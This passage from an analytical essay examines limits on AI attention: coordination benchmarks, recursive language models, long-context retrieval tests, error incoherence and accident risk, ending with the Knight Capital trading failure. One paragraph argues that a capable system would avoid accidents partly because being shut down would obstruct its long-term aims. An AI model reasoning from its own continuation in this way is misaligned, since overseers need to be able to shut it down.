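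They also varied the size of the teams directly, up to nine agents. An older Google model did best with seven, while a newer one peaked with fewer when the agents debated as equals. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar figure for agents building applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams as coordination took up more of the effort. These numbers come from particular models with particular ways of communicating, and may be a poor guide to how a million copies of a superhuman system would perform. Kim and colleagues suggest that models that exchanged internal states instead of text might behave differently, which is what Patel hopes for.

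Tran and Kiela tested their information-theoretic argument on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as who was mayor of the city where a certain novelist was born. They gave one agent and five kinds of team equal budgets of thinking tokens. With 500 tokens, the single agent answered 39.0% of questions correctly on average, and the best kind of team, a pair of debaters, answered 38.0%. With only 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the debaters answered 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was either the best or statistically level with the best. Tran and Kiela warn that Google's models did not keep exactly to budget, which can make teams look better than they are. So when a question fits comfortably in one agent's input, a team mostly adds computation without improving accuracy.

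Watching a large plant is different, because no agent sees everything. Several benchmarks recreate this by giving each agent only part of the information. In one of them, HiddenBench, groups of agents with scattered information did much worse than one agent that had all of it, according to *PerspectiveGap* (2026). The agents seem to struggle with combining information rather than sharing it. In the 1,620 experiments of *Silo-Bench* (2026), agents actively exchanged information and formed communication networks suited to the task, but consistently failed to combine what they had gathered into a correct answer. On the most complex tasks, coordination overhead cancelled out the entire gain from working in parallel. Agents that emerged as leaders became bottlenecks and made results on complex tasks worse.

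Better models may not automatically coordinate well. In *CRAFT*, Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy (2026) gave several agents different partial views of a three-dimensional structure that the agents had to build together by talking. Across 15 models, stronger reasoning did not reliably improve coordination, and better communication by individual agents did not guarantee success. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), which uses a maze that each agent sees from a different view, suggests that agents need to recognise their own uncertainty and interpret that of others. It also notes that the memory and bandwidth limits that lead people to use several agents often prevent those agents from sharing everything. A much more capable system might overcome these failures, but the evidence so far does not show that better reasoning alone would be enough.

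### Splitting one long input

Copies do much better when the original material stays where any of them can consult it. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested such a system in *Recursive Language Models* (2025). A language model normally reads its whole input at once, up to a maximum length, and tends to do worse as the input gets longer. A recursive language model instead keeps the input outside the model, as data in a programming environment. The main model sees only a few facts about the input, such as its length and opening words. It then writes short programs that cut the input into pieces, send each piece to another model and store the answers, repeating this until it has a result.

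In one test, the input was 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens, and the question required facts from several of them. GPT-5 could hold only 272,000 tokens, so it scored 0%. An agent that kept summarising what it had read scored 70.5%. A recursive version of GPT-5, which could call other models, scored 91.3%, and it scored 88.0% without those calls. An ordinary coding agent that kept the documents in a file scored 94.0%. Most of the gain here therefore came from storing the text outside the model.

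The results were different on a second task, which had a much shorter text but required considering nearly every pair of entries in it. GPT-5 and the summarising agent both scored 0.1 out of 100, and the coding agent scored 4.8. The recursive system scored 58 when it could make one layer of calls and 76 when those calls could make further calls, three layers deep. The task had only 20 questions, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the gap is large.

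In similar tasks, Zhang and colleagues saw the recursive system use its calls to classify the entries line by line. Once the entries have labels, an ordinary program can go through half a million pairs in well under a second, so the system did not need a model to examine each one. The 499,500 pairs in the earlier calculation take a lot of a model's attention only if finding the ones that count requires judging each pair separately, rather than applying a simple rule.

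A system also has to know how to divide a problem. On a set of long reasoning problems, making a later model, GPT-5.2, recursive raised its overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%. But its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%, and on computer science from 40.4% to 11.0%. When Zhang and colleagues added hints about how to break the problems down, these two scores rose to 32.0% and 46.0%. In this case people supplied guidance on dividing the problems, which was work the copies couldn't share. With Qwen3-Coder, which made more programming mistakes, extra layers of recursion lowered the score on three of the four main tasks because the calls repeated those mistakes.

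*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes each call as solving its part of the problem in a separate context and returning only the answer. This keeps the main model's input short, but it leaves out anything the call was not instructed to report. Suppose the calls are instructed to classify each letter in a pile as praise or complaint, and one letter contains a bomb threat. The answer for that letter may be just "complaint" unless the instructions also cover anything unusual. The letter is still in storage, so the main model could read it again if something prompted it to. Live measurements can be read again only if someone recorded them.

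### What copies could have done at Milford Haven

Enough copies could have read all 275 alarms at Milford Haven in time. But at least one copy would have had to compare the valve reading with other readings from the plant to notice that it was false.

Copies might have managed that too. If each alarm had come from a separate instrument, there would have been 37,675 pairs of instruments, and a thousand copies, each taking a second per pair, could have compared them all in 38 seconds. Comparing every triple would have taken them 57 minutes, but the final flood of alarms lasted only 11. Ten thousand copies could have finished the triples in time. Money can buy most of the attention needed to monitor a single plant, even when the danger lies in a combination.

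Interpreting the comparisons would have been harder than making them. If one pair in a hundred had looked odd, the coordinator would have received 377 warnings, more than the number of alarms that overwhelmed the two operators. A capable coordinator could have read them almost instantly, but it would still have had to judge which ones pointed to the false valve reading and which were harmless effects of a plant already in trouble. More copies could have checked each warning separately, but many would have had the same cause, and finding it requires considering them together.

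## Do today's AI systems run short of attention, and does scale cure it?

A language model can consider several hundred warnings together only if they all fit in its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time, including its instructions, any documents and its own earlier output. Some windows now hold a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. At perhaps 30 tokens each, the 275 alarms at Milford Haven would fill less than 1% of such a window. But a fact in the window can still have no effect on the model's answer, and since 2023 researchers have been measuring how often this happens.

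### How a transformer reads its window

A transformer's attention weights come from scores. For each token it processes, it scores the earlier tokens by how relevant they seem. If sᵢ is the score of token i, then

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ/τ) / (sum of exp(sⱼ/τ) over all the tokens j)

where τ is a constant that sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. The weights always sum to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it.

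Suppose one token matters and all the others have the same lower score. The important token's lead is the difference between the two scores, divided by τ.

| Tokens in the window | Weight on the token that matters, with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for a weight of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 9.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 14.2 |

If the important token's score leads the others by a fixed amount, its share of the attention weight shrinks toward zero as the text gets longer. But the lead it needs grows only with the logarithm of the length, so a window 10,000 times longer needs a lead less than three times as large, and a network might well learn to produce one. Text that resembles the token the model needs is a harder problem, because if ten other tokens score as high as the right one, the right one can get at most an eleventh of the weight. A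 transformer runs many of these calculations in parallel, each with its own weights, so the model as a whole can follow many things at once.

Longer inputs also take more computing power. If a model compares every token with every other, n tokens make about n² pairs, so a thousand tokens make a million pairs and a million tokens make a trillion. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason developers often trained early transformers with windows of only 512 to 2,048 tokens. Better chips and algorithms have since made far longer windows practical.

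Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, point out that the formula for the weights has the same form as the optimal choice rule in the economic theory of rational inattention. In that theory, an agent is more likely to take an action the higher its payoff, and the price of information takes the place of τ. When information is free, the agent always takes the best action, just as a transformer puts nearly all its weight on the highest score when τ is close to zero.

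The likeness is only partial. The price of information in the economic theory reflects a real cost or limit, whereas τ in a transformer is usually the square root of the length of the lists of numbers the model compares. Nobody sets it by working out what the model can safely ignore. The scores come from training and may be badly wrong about what matters.

Attention weights are therefore one cause of limited attention in the wider sense, but an agent built on a transformer can also miss information that was never in its context window. Suppose a refinery has 10,000 sensors, each sending a five-token report every second. The reports would fill a million-token window in 20 seconds. Having the model read each report once would cost about $43,000 a day at $10 per million tokens, the standard price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An ordinary program could check every report against a threshold for almost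 nothing and pass on only the exceptions. But the model would then never receive two readings that are normal separately but dangerous together, like the flows into and out of the overflowing tank.

### Finding one fact among many

Liu and colleagues tested whether models use everything in their windows. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into a search engine and gave the models 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia with each one. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others did not, though a search system had ranked them as most relevant to the question. The researchers then moved the passage with the answer to different positions and left everything else the same.

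Models did best when the right passage came first or last, and much worse when it was in the middle. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo could drop by more than 20%. It answered 88.3% of the questions when it had only the right passage, and 56.1% when it had no passages and relied on what it had learned in training. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the worst position, it scored below 56.1%, so it did better with no passages at all. These drops occurred with at most about 3,000 tokens of passages, or a few printed pages.

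A larger window did not help by itself. OpenAI sold a version of the same model with a window four times as long, and the two versions performed nearly identically on inputs that fit both. In a second test, the model had to look up one random code in a list of up to 300 pairs of codes. Some models failed even at this, but Anthropic's Claude 1.3 was almost perfect, so evidently not every model had such limits, even in 2023.

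The lookup test allows a shortcut because the code in the question appears word for word in the list. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed this shortcut in *NoLiMa* by hiding a relevant sentence in a long irrelevant text and writing questions that shared as few words with that sentence as possible. For example, a question might ask which character has been to Croatia when the text says only that Marta keeps a boat in Split. To recognize the sentence as relevant, the model has to connect Split with Croatia.

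Modarressi and colleagues tested 13 models whose makers claimed windows of at least 128,000 tokens. All did well on texts under 1,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the smallest claimed window, 11 of the 13 scored less than half of what they scored on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Models that reason at length before answering also did worse as texts got longer. The researchers think the attention mechanism has more trouble finding the relevant sentence in a long text when that sentence shares no words with the question. The table above suggests how this could happen, since such a sentence probably has a smaller lead over the rest.

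Some later work shows how much accuracy on long texts depends on a model's design. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports NoLiMa results for two small open models. As the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 17.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 30.6% to 4.0% for Qwen3-4B. Adjusting how the models represent token positions to suit the question raised these scores to 56.5% and 29.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 38.0% and 8.3% for Qwen3-4B. This change recovered much of the accuracy Qwen2.5-7B had lost on longer text, but its accuracy still roughly halved over the same range, and Qwen3-4B's fell by more than three quarters.

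A model's score depends on the kind of text surrounding the important fact, as well as the amount. In experiments on NoLiMa, *UNREAL* (2026) found that passages a search system had picked as relevant lowered the score more than random passages did, and the gap widened as the number of passages grew. On LOFT, another set of long-input tasks, every version of the system that read only selected passages did better than reading everything. Rational inattention would predict this for a reader with limited capacity. A reader with unlimited capacity would not do worse with extra text, because it could ignore it.

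### The attention budget

Drawing on tests like these, Anthropic's 2025 post *Effective context engineering for AI agents* says that language models have an "attention budget", which every new token uses up a little. One reason it gives is that the number of pairs of tokens grows with the square of the text's length, so a model's ability to follow those relationships gets "stretched thin". Another is that models see more short texts than long ones in training, so they have less practice with connections across a whole context window. The post describes the result as a gradual loss of precision rather than a sudden failure.

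The first reason describes a computing requirement more than a limit on accuracy. A model that computes all trillion pairs has not run out of anything and can still put its weight in the right places. The second reason concerns training, which developers can change. Neither shows that a larger or better-trained model must have the same trouble, although Anthropic wrote that the decline appears in all models and that it expected context windows of every size to suffer from irrelevant material for the foreseeable future.

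Its advice is to find the smallest set of informative tokens that will produce the desired result. One method, compaction, has the model summarise its work when its context window is nearly full and start again from the summary. Another has it write notes to a file to consult later. When Anthropic had its model Claude play the video game Pokémon, Claude's notes included maps and counts, such as a tally of the 1,234 steps spent training its Pokémon in one area. It read the notes after each reset and continued playing for hours. A third method gives parts of a job to copies of the model, which each report back in a page or two.

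These methods all require someone to decide what to keep. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. The rational agent made the same mistake when it stopped watching a quantity that seldom moved. Storing the original text makes it possible to recover those details. According to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can keep notes in OpenAI's coding tool and search its earlier context windows for details the notes left out, but it must first suspect that something is missing.

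### Windows of a million tokens

The best results on long inputs have improved quickly. OpenAI's announcement gives scores on the eight-"needle" version of a test called MRCR v2. The model reads a long conversation containing eight nearly identical requests, for example for poems on the same subject, and has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third, so it must tell the eight apart and keep track of their order. The website CodingFleet gives earlier scores on the same test, which it credits to a previous OpenAI announcement.

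| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

In the longest range, the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 63.4 points to 3.7 in three steps. GPT-3.5-Turbo had trouble with a few thousand tokens in 2023, while Astra handles inputs about 300 times as long on a task that looks harder. No person could read ten novels' worth of conversation once and then reproduce the right one of eight similar passages. In his blog post *GPT-6 Astra*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long inputs, though he noted that OpenAI had reported most of the model's scores itself. OpenAI soon released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the *GPT-6 Astra* page from Artificial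 Analysis, a firm that compares AI models.

Progress has been uneven across companies and even within one. CodingFleet puts Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 26.3% in the longest range and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 32.2%. The news site AIgazine reported 78.3% for the previous version, Claude Opus 4.6, with a million-token window, up from about 18.5% for earlier versions. The two Claude figures may come from different settings. If they are comparable, the newer model did much worse on this test, which would mean skill with long inputs depends on particular training choices and doesn't come automatically with general ability.

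A near-perfect score on MRCR also leaves several abilities untested. The question names what to find, so the model can search for matching words, even if there are eight matches. The long-context part of OpenAI's table has no test like NoLiMa, where there are no matching words to search for. The model also has to find only one passage. When Zhang, Kraska and Khattab asked about nearly every pair of entries in a fairly short text, GPT-5 scored close to zero. A newer model's ability to find one passage in a million tokens is little evidence of how it would do on that task. Finally, the text doesn't change while the model reads it, so MRCR does not test whether a model can keep up with changes.

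*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a stricter test based on NoLiMa. Its texts run up to a million characters, and the model has to cite the sentence that supports its answer. Some of the hidden sentences contradict common knowledge, so a model that answers from memory without finding the sentence would fail.

### How models spend their effort

Models need capacity for reasoning as well as reading. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and each step takes time and computing. An agent with limited capacity should use more of it on harder problems, and switch to a method that needs less computing when that would work well enough. Psychologists call this resource rationality, which means choosing a way of thinking whose expected benefit exceeds the value of the time and effort it takes by as much as possible. It applies the idea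 of rational inattention to computing instead of information.

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, tested whether language models do this without anyone having trained them to save effort. In their task, the model sees a table of trials. Each trial lists the settings of between 3 and 16 on/off variables, and an outcome that depends on just two of them through a known logical rule. The model has to name the two. There are two natural methods:

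- Permutation takes one pair of variables at a time and checks it against the trials. The model has to remember only the pair it is checking.
- Elimination takes one trial at a time and crosses out every pair that the trial rules out. The model has to remember which pairs remain.

The number of pairs to check rises from 3 with 3 variables to 120 with 16. Hu and colleagues gave 3,000 of these problems to two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Another language model then classified the method in each reasoning model's written reasoning. The reasoning models mostly used permutation when there were few variables and moved towards elimination when there were more. With more trials, they moved slightly back towards permutation.

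The exception was the XOR rule, under which the outcome is "on" when exactly one of the two variables is on. Here the DeepSeek model used elimination less than on other rules, and the Alibaba model almost never used it. Hu and colleagues explain that a single trial can rule out a huge number of pairs under a rule like AND, which requires both variables to be on, but not under XOR. This is true of only some trials. Suppose 8 of 16 variables are on in each trial. Under AND, an "on" outcome leaves 28 of the 120 pairs, but an "off" outcome leaves 92. Under XOR, "on" leaves 64 and "off" leaves 56. If each pair is equally likely to be the right one, an XOR trial therefore removes more pairs on average.

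A difference in how much the model has to remember seems the better explanation. After an "on" trial under AND, it has to remember only 8 variables. After an XOR trial, it has to remember two groups of 8 and that the answer includes one variable from each, and every further trial splits the groups again. If this explanation is right, the models do seem to respond to how demanding a method is, as Hu and colleagues argue.

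More reasoning also gave better answers. The reasoning models were nearly always right whatever the rule. Ordinary models, which also wrote out some steps, did worse on XOR as the number of variables grew. An ordinary model told to answer without writing out any steps quickly fell to chance accuracy or below. The length of the reasoning grew in proportion to the number of variables, even though the number of pairs grew much faster.

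This is some evidence that resource rationality emerges on its own when models reason at length, though not the compelling evidence Hu and colleagues call it. Their best statistical model of the choice of method explains only a small part of the variation (its pseudo-R² is 0.16, where 1 is a perfect fit). They did not measure how much computation each method took, so they could not show that the model chose the one that took less. A model that had merely learned from human writing that people cross out options when there are many would behave in much the same way. The results do show that these models don't apply one fixed procedure to every problem. Because the task presents only one matter, it can't test whether a model can judge which of a thousand deserves its effort.

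### Systematic and incoherent errors

More capacity may reduce some kinds of error faster than others. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing inconsistent things. They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0 for perfectly consistent mistakes to 1 for purely random ones.

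Suppose two models repeatedly answer the same ten questions, each with four options. The first always gets the same six questions right and, on each of the other four, always chooses the same wrong option. The second is right 60% of the time on every question and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. With squared error, one of the measures the researchers used, both have a total error of 8, but the first has an error-incoherence of 0 and the second about 0.73.

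The distinction matters because averaging the answers of many copies helps the second model but not the first. With 32 answers to each question, the second model's variance falls to 1/32 of what it was, and its total error falls from 8 to about 2.3. The first model would give the same answer all 32 times. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with OpenAI's o4-mini on hard science questions, where averaging up to 32 answers cut the variance in proportion and left the bias unchanged. But they point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't reset it and try again, so it can't average its actions.

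The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. On every task, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer, so they also compared answers to the same question. The longer half were about as accurate as the shorter half, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

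Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty, and improved fastest on the hardest. Their remaining errors became more consistent on the easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest, where bias fell faster than variance. The researchers call this trend on the hardest questions noisy, but found it more clearly when they trained transformers of different sizes to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, they seemed to learn the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

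Hägele and colleagues did not test why this happens, but they suggest that variance builds up over many steps unless something corrects it. If each step adds a random error with a variance of 1, the variance after 100 steps is 100. If the agent also removes half of its current error at each step, the variance never rises above about 1.3. So an agent can manage a long task if it keeps checking for errors, which takes some of its attention.

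Longer reasoning may also be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause. A model that takes a wrong turn may need more steps to recover, which makes its answer both longer and less predictable. The experiments offer some support for this. Instructing the models to reason for longer improved their accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused incoherence, incoherence should have risen.

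### What the measure leaves out

The headline result is easy to misread because error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model can therefore become "more incoherent" while making fewer random mistakes. Suppose its total error falls from 0.8 to 0.1, while the part due to variance falls from 0.4 to 0.08. Its error-incoherence has risen from 50% to 80%, but its behaviour has become five times less variable, and a person who relies on it would be much better off.

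Variable answers also don't prove that a model has no consistent aim. A chess player who wants to win may open with a different move in every game. Hägele and colleagues measure both bias and variance against a target they chose, so an agent that pursued some other goal in many different ways could score as highly incoherent. They limited most of their tests to tasks with clear right answers, which makes the measurements solid but leaves out the open-ended goals that worry many safety researchers. They acknowledge that they had little reason to expect badly specified goals in these tasks. They worry that if the training goal itself is wrong, bias would come to dominate as models improve.

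Their other evidence that intelligence brings incoherence is weaker. In a survey, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked more intelligent were ranked less coherent. But the survey measured people's perceptions, and people may find it easier to describe a single goal for an ant than for a university.

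The split between bias and variance also doesn't separate failures of attention from other failures. An agent that notices different warnings each time it looks at a crowded panel will make variable errors. An agent that assumes a quantity never changes, and so never checks it, will make the same error every time. Both have too little attention for everything in front of them, but the first would look incoherent and the second biased. Repeating the work with more copies would help only the first agent.

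### From these models to superhuman ones

All these tests measure particular systems, and some of the limits they found lasted only a year or two. By September 2026, the best models could use the middle of a long text, which transformers had struggled to do in 2023, and they avoided the collapse in accuracy near a million tokens that tests had still found early in 2026. These tests are therefore weak evidence about what a superhuman system could never do, especially since the next design may not even use weights that sum to 1. The limits that come from chaos, or from rivals with equally fast computers, don't depend on the design.

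A better guide is how the limit changes from one generation of models to the next. Researchers could track this by recording the longest input that each model uses about as well as a short one. They would need new tests each time, because developers can train for a known test. They would need some tests in which the question shares no words with the relevant passage, and some that require combining many parts of the text. They would also have to record how much relevant material people give the systems.

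If the length of text a model can use reliably grows faster than the relevant material in its job, the limit is vanishing in practice. Suppose a model can reliably use 100,000 tokens and its job involves 200,000 relevant ones, so it can handle half the job. If its usable length grows tenfold and the material only doubles, it has two and a half times the room it needs. If both grow tenfold, because the owner gives the better model a bigger job, it still handles only half. A test based on the original job would show a large improvement in both cases, since the model could now use five times as many tokens as that job involves.

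We can compare errors in a similar way. The limit would be vanishing if variance on the hardest tasks fell as fast as bias and errors stopped becoming more erratic in longer runs. It would be moving to harder tasks if each generation became reliable on tasks that used to be hard but still failed erratically over longer runs on tasks at the new edge of its ability. The Qwen3 results on easy and hard questions look somewhat like the second pattern, but they come from a single family of models with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and larger models improved fastest on the hardest questions.

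The MRCR scores seem to fit the first pattern, but only for finding a passage in a fixed text. Most published results on NoLiMa-style questions are for models from 2024 or very small ones, so they can't show the trend among the best systems. None of these tests measures how well a model keeps up with a stream that changes while the model reads it.

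## Would the limits that remain cause accidents?

Whether an agent causes an accident when it falls behind a stream of events depends partly on what it does about the things it can't follow. People ignore nearly everything around them and usually come to no harm, because they aren't acting on most of it.

### Gaps and decisions

A driver in thick fog who knows she can't see far can slow down enough to stop within the distance she can see. She is likely to hit a stopped lorry only if she wrongly thinks she can see far enough, or if she knows she can't and drives fast anyway because she is late. Overload likewise causes an accident only if the agent has a gap in what it follows and either doesn't know about the gap or decides to accept it.

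More computing power can narrow the gap, except where chaos or equally fast rivals prevent this. It may also help the agent notice the gap, since noticing takes spare capacity. But it doesn't by itself change how much risk the agent will take.

The operators at Milford Haven could have shut down the unit, but a pilot who loses track of several failing instruments can't stop in mid-air to think. An agent can only decline a job like the pilot's before starting, when it knows least about how hard the job will be.

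### How a capable agent could avoid accidents

A careful agent only needs to know how often it misses things, not what they are. If 99% of the judgements it calls 99% certain are true, it can treat each one as a 1% risk and decide whether that is acceptable. If the risk is too high, it can leave a wider margin, look again or decline the job.

The agent can also test a new procedure where a failure would do little damage. If the procedure fails in 1% of uses, 300 trials have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. The agent can wait for the results before deciding whether to use the procedure on something that matters.

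Greater capability makes all of these precautions easier. A check that takes a person one second would take a system a thousand times as fast only a millisecond. A tired person might skip the check, but the system can run it every time, or have a copy run it. The system would also have a reason to avoid accidents, whatever its goals, because accidents destroy resources and may lead people to shut down whatever caused them, which would get in the way of nearly any long-term aim. On this view, more capable agents are better able to avoid accidents and have more to lose from them.

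This case is persuasive for an agent that accurately estimates how much it doesn't know and sets its own pace. But someone else often sets the agent's pace, and its estimates are likely to be worst where it has hardly looked, as with the quantity that stayed still for a thousand steps and then jumped.

### Load as a choice

An agent's load depends partly on its owner, who may give a faster system more work. Psychologists call a similar habit in people risk compensation. For example, a driver who gets better brakes may follow the car in front more closely.

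In 1997 the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that organisations tend to drift in this direction. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job, so work gradually moves towards the boundary of what is safe unless something counteracts these pressures. People often see the boundary only after they have crossed it. Rasmussen thought this drift explained disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl better than a coincidence of unrelated errors did.

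The queue from the discussion of fast AI systems shows why the drift is tempting. An urgent event may have to wait behind ten or more others, and how often that happens depends on the load:

| Load | Work done, compared with a load of 0.5 | Chance that a new event finds ten or more ahead of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 60% |

Raising a machine's load from 0.5 to 0.9 gets its owner 80% more work every day, but it also makes long queues about 350 times as common. The owner may not notice this until an urgent task is stuck in one. A faster machine clears its queue sooner, so the delay matters only if the urgent task can't wait even that long.

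Competition can make it hard to stay careful. A firm that stays at 0.5 pays 1.8 times as much for machine time per job as one running at 0.9. If running at 0.9 causes a ruinous accident once every ten years on average, a careless firm has a 74% chance of avoiding one for three years. A careful rival that can afford the higher costs for only three years would then fail first about three times in four.

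The agent or its owner may also not have to pay for all the harm. Suppose each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 million of damage, and a $1 check would remove nearly all of that risk. The expected damage is $10 per action, so the check is worth making. But an agent that bears only 5% of the damage would be spending $1 to save itself 50 cents. The same result holds in Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model for people with limited liability. An agent indifferent to harm has even less reason to pay for the check, except to avoid accidents that people would notice and trace to it.

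These pressures don't always lead to more accidents. Airlines compete fiercely, yet they carry many times as many passengers as in the 1970s, and fewer die in a typical year. Regulators, accident investigators and insurers made carelessness expensive, and the industry used part of its technical progress to improve safety. The argument for chosen load therefore gives reason to expect accidents where nobody does the work of regulators, investigators and insurers, or where the activity they oversee grows faster than they can follow.

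AI development may be a field where better tools lead to faster work and smaller safety margins. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes a November 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration came from AI. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. During the same period, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. These figures show that better tools led to faster work, but not whether the company's safety margins shrank. That would require a measure of how much checking each change received.

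### Reliability and volume

A system can be much more reliable than a person and still cause more disasters, because it does more. Suppose a person takes 100 actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. A system is a thousand times more reliable per action but takes 10 million actions a day:

| | Person | System |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 100 | 10 million |
| Chance of disaster per action | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
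| Expected disasters per year | 0.0365 | 3.65 |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 3.6% | 97% |

The system would have to be 100,000 times more reliable per action than the person to cause as few disasters a year. But doing the same amount of work would take 100,000 people, who would cause an average of 3,650 disasters a year. The system would prevent nearly all of those disasters if it replaced these people, but it would add an average of 3.65 a year if nobody would otherwise have taken its 10 million actions.

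The expected number of disasters is the same even if the actions are linked, as long as the risk averages one in a billion across all of them. This is because expectations add whether or not events are independent. The 97% does assume independence. If one shared mistake caused disasters in batches of 365, the same average risk would mean about one batch every hundred years, and a 99% chance of no disaster in a given year. A system made of identical copies could therefore have a long, clean record and still eventually have a very large accident.

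The assumption of constant risk would not hold for a careful agent, because danger is rarely spread evenly across actions. If one action in a thousand carries all of it, the system takes 10,000 dangerous actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. An agent that recognises 99% of these and declines them or makes them safe would cause an average of 0.0365 disasters a year, the same rate as the person, while giving up only about a thousandth of its work.

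The agent could also learn from its mistakes. If the disaster rate stays constant, the first disaster comes after 100 days on average. But if near misses happen ten times as often as disasters and have the same cause, an agent that stops at its first near miss and removes the cause has a one-in-eleven chance of suffering a disaster first. This works only if the agent notices the near miss and fixes the cause rather than the symptom.

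The risk per action may rise with load, so a rate measured in quiet conditions may understate the risk when the system is busy. Very low rates are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the risk is below one in a billion per action, someone would have to observe about 3 billion actions without a disaster. That is 300 days of the system's normal work, during which everyone would be exposed to the risk being measured.

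### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, is a good test of both cases because its software was fast, its mistake was simple and it paid for most of the damage itself. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unwanted trading. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, begins its account with a change to Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

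1. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked.
2. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched this function on.
3. The old function used to stop when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of the code that counted completed trades, and it never retested the function afterwards.
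4. When the market opened, the eighth server processed 212 customer orders that Knight had received earlier, and kept sending out new orders for each of them without stopping.

About 4 million trades went through, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

Knight had the information to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning until trading opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error in the old function. One person could have read them all, since they came an average of 55 seconds apart. But Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Another part of Knight's system registered that the 212 orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to the router.

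The staff failed to attend to these messages even though they had enough time, because nobody had decided that the messages deserved any of it. They also didn't know about the gap. When Knight reviewed its safeguards the year before, it listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

Once trading began, the staff knew something was wrong. Senior employees saw huge positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. No program connected that limit to the router. The monitoring tool didn't display the limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which made those servers malfunction like the eighth.

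The staff knew they were acting without understanding the situation. The SEC found that they had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. They seem to have stayed connected more because they lacked a plan than because they were willing to accept a known risk. Nothing in the order suggests that anyone wanted to gamble, so goals explain little of this accident.

The remedies were simple, which supports the view that a capable agent would have avoided the accident. A second technician could have caught the missing code. A short program could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, an automatic stop at the $2 million limit would have ended the trading within a second. Legitimate trades passed through the same account, so a real stop might have needed a higher limit, but even a $200 million limit would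 have stopped the trading in under 90 seconds.

Knight had a reason to consider such measures ten months earlier. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. According to the SEC, it responded to such events "narrowly", making only changes that would prevent the same problem from recurring. Companies can fail to learn from near misses in this way because fixing one fault takes less attention than looking for others, which can then cause the next accident.

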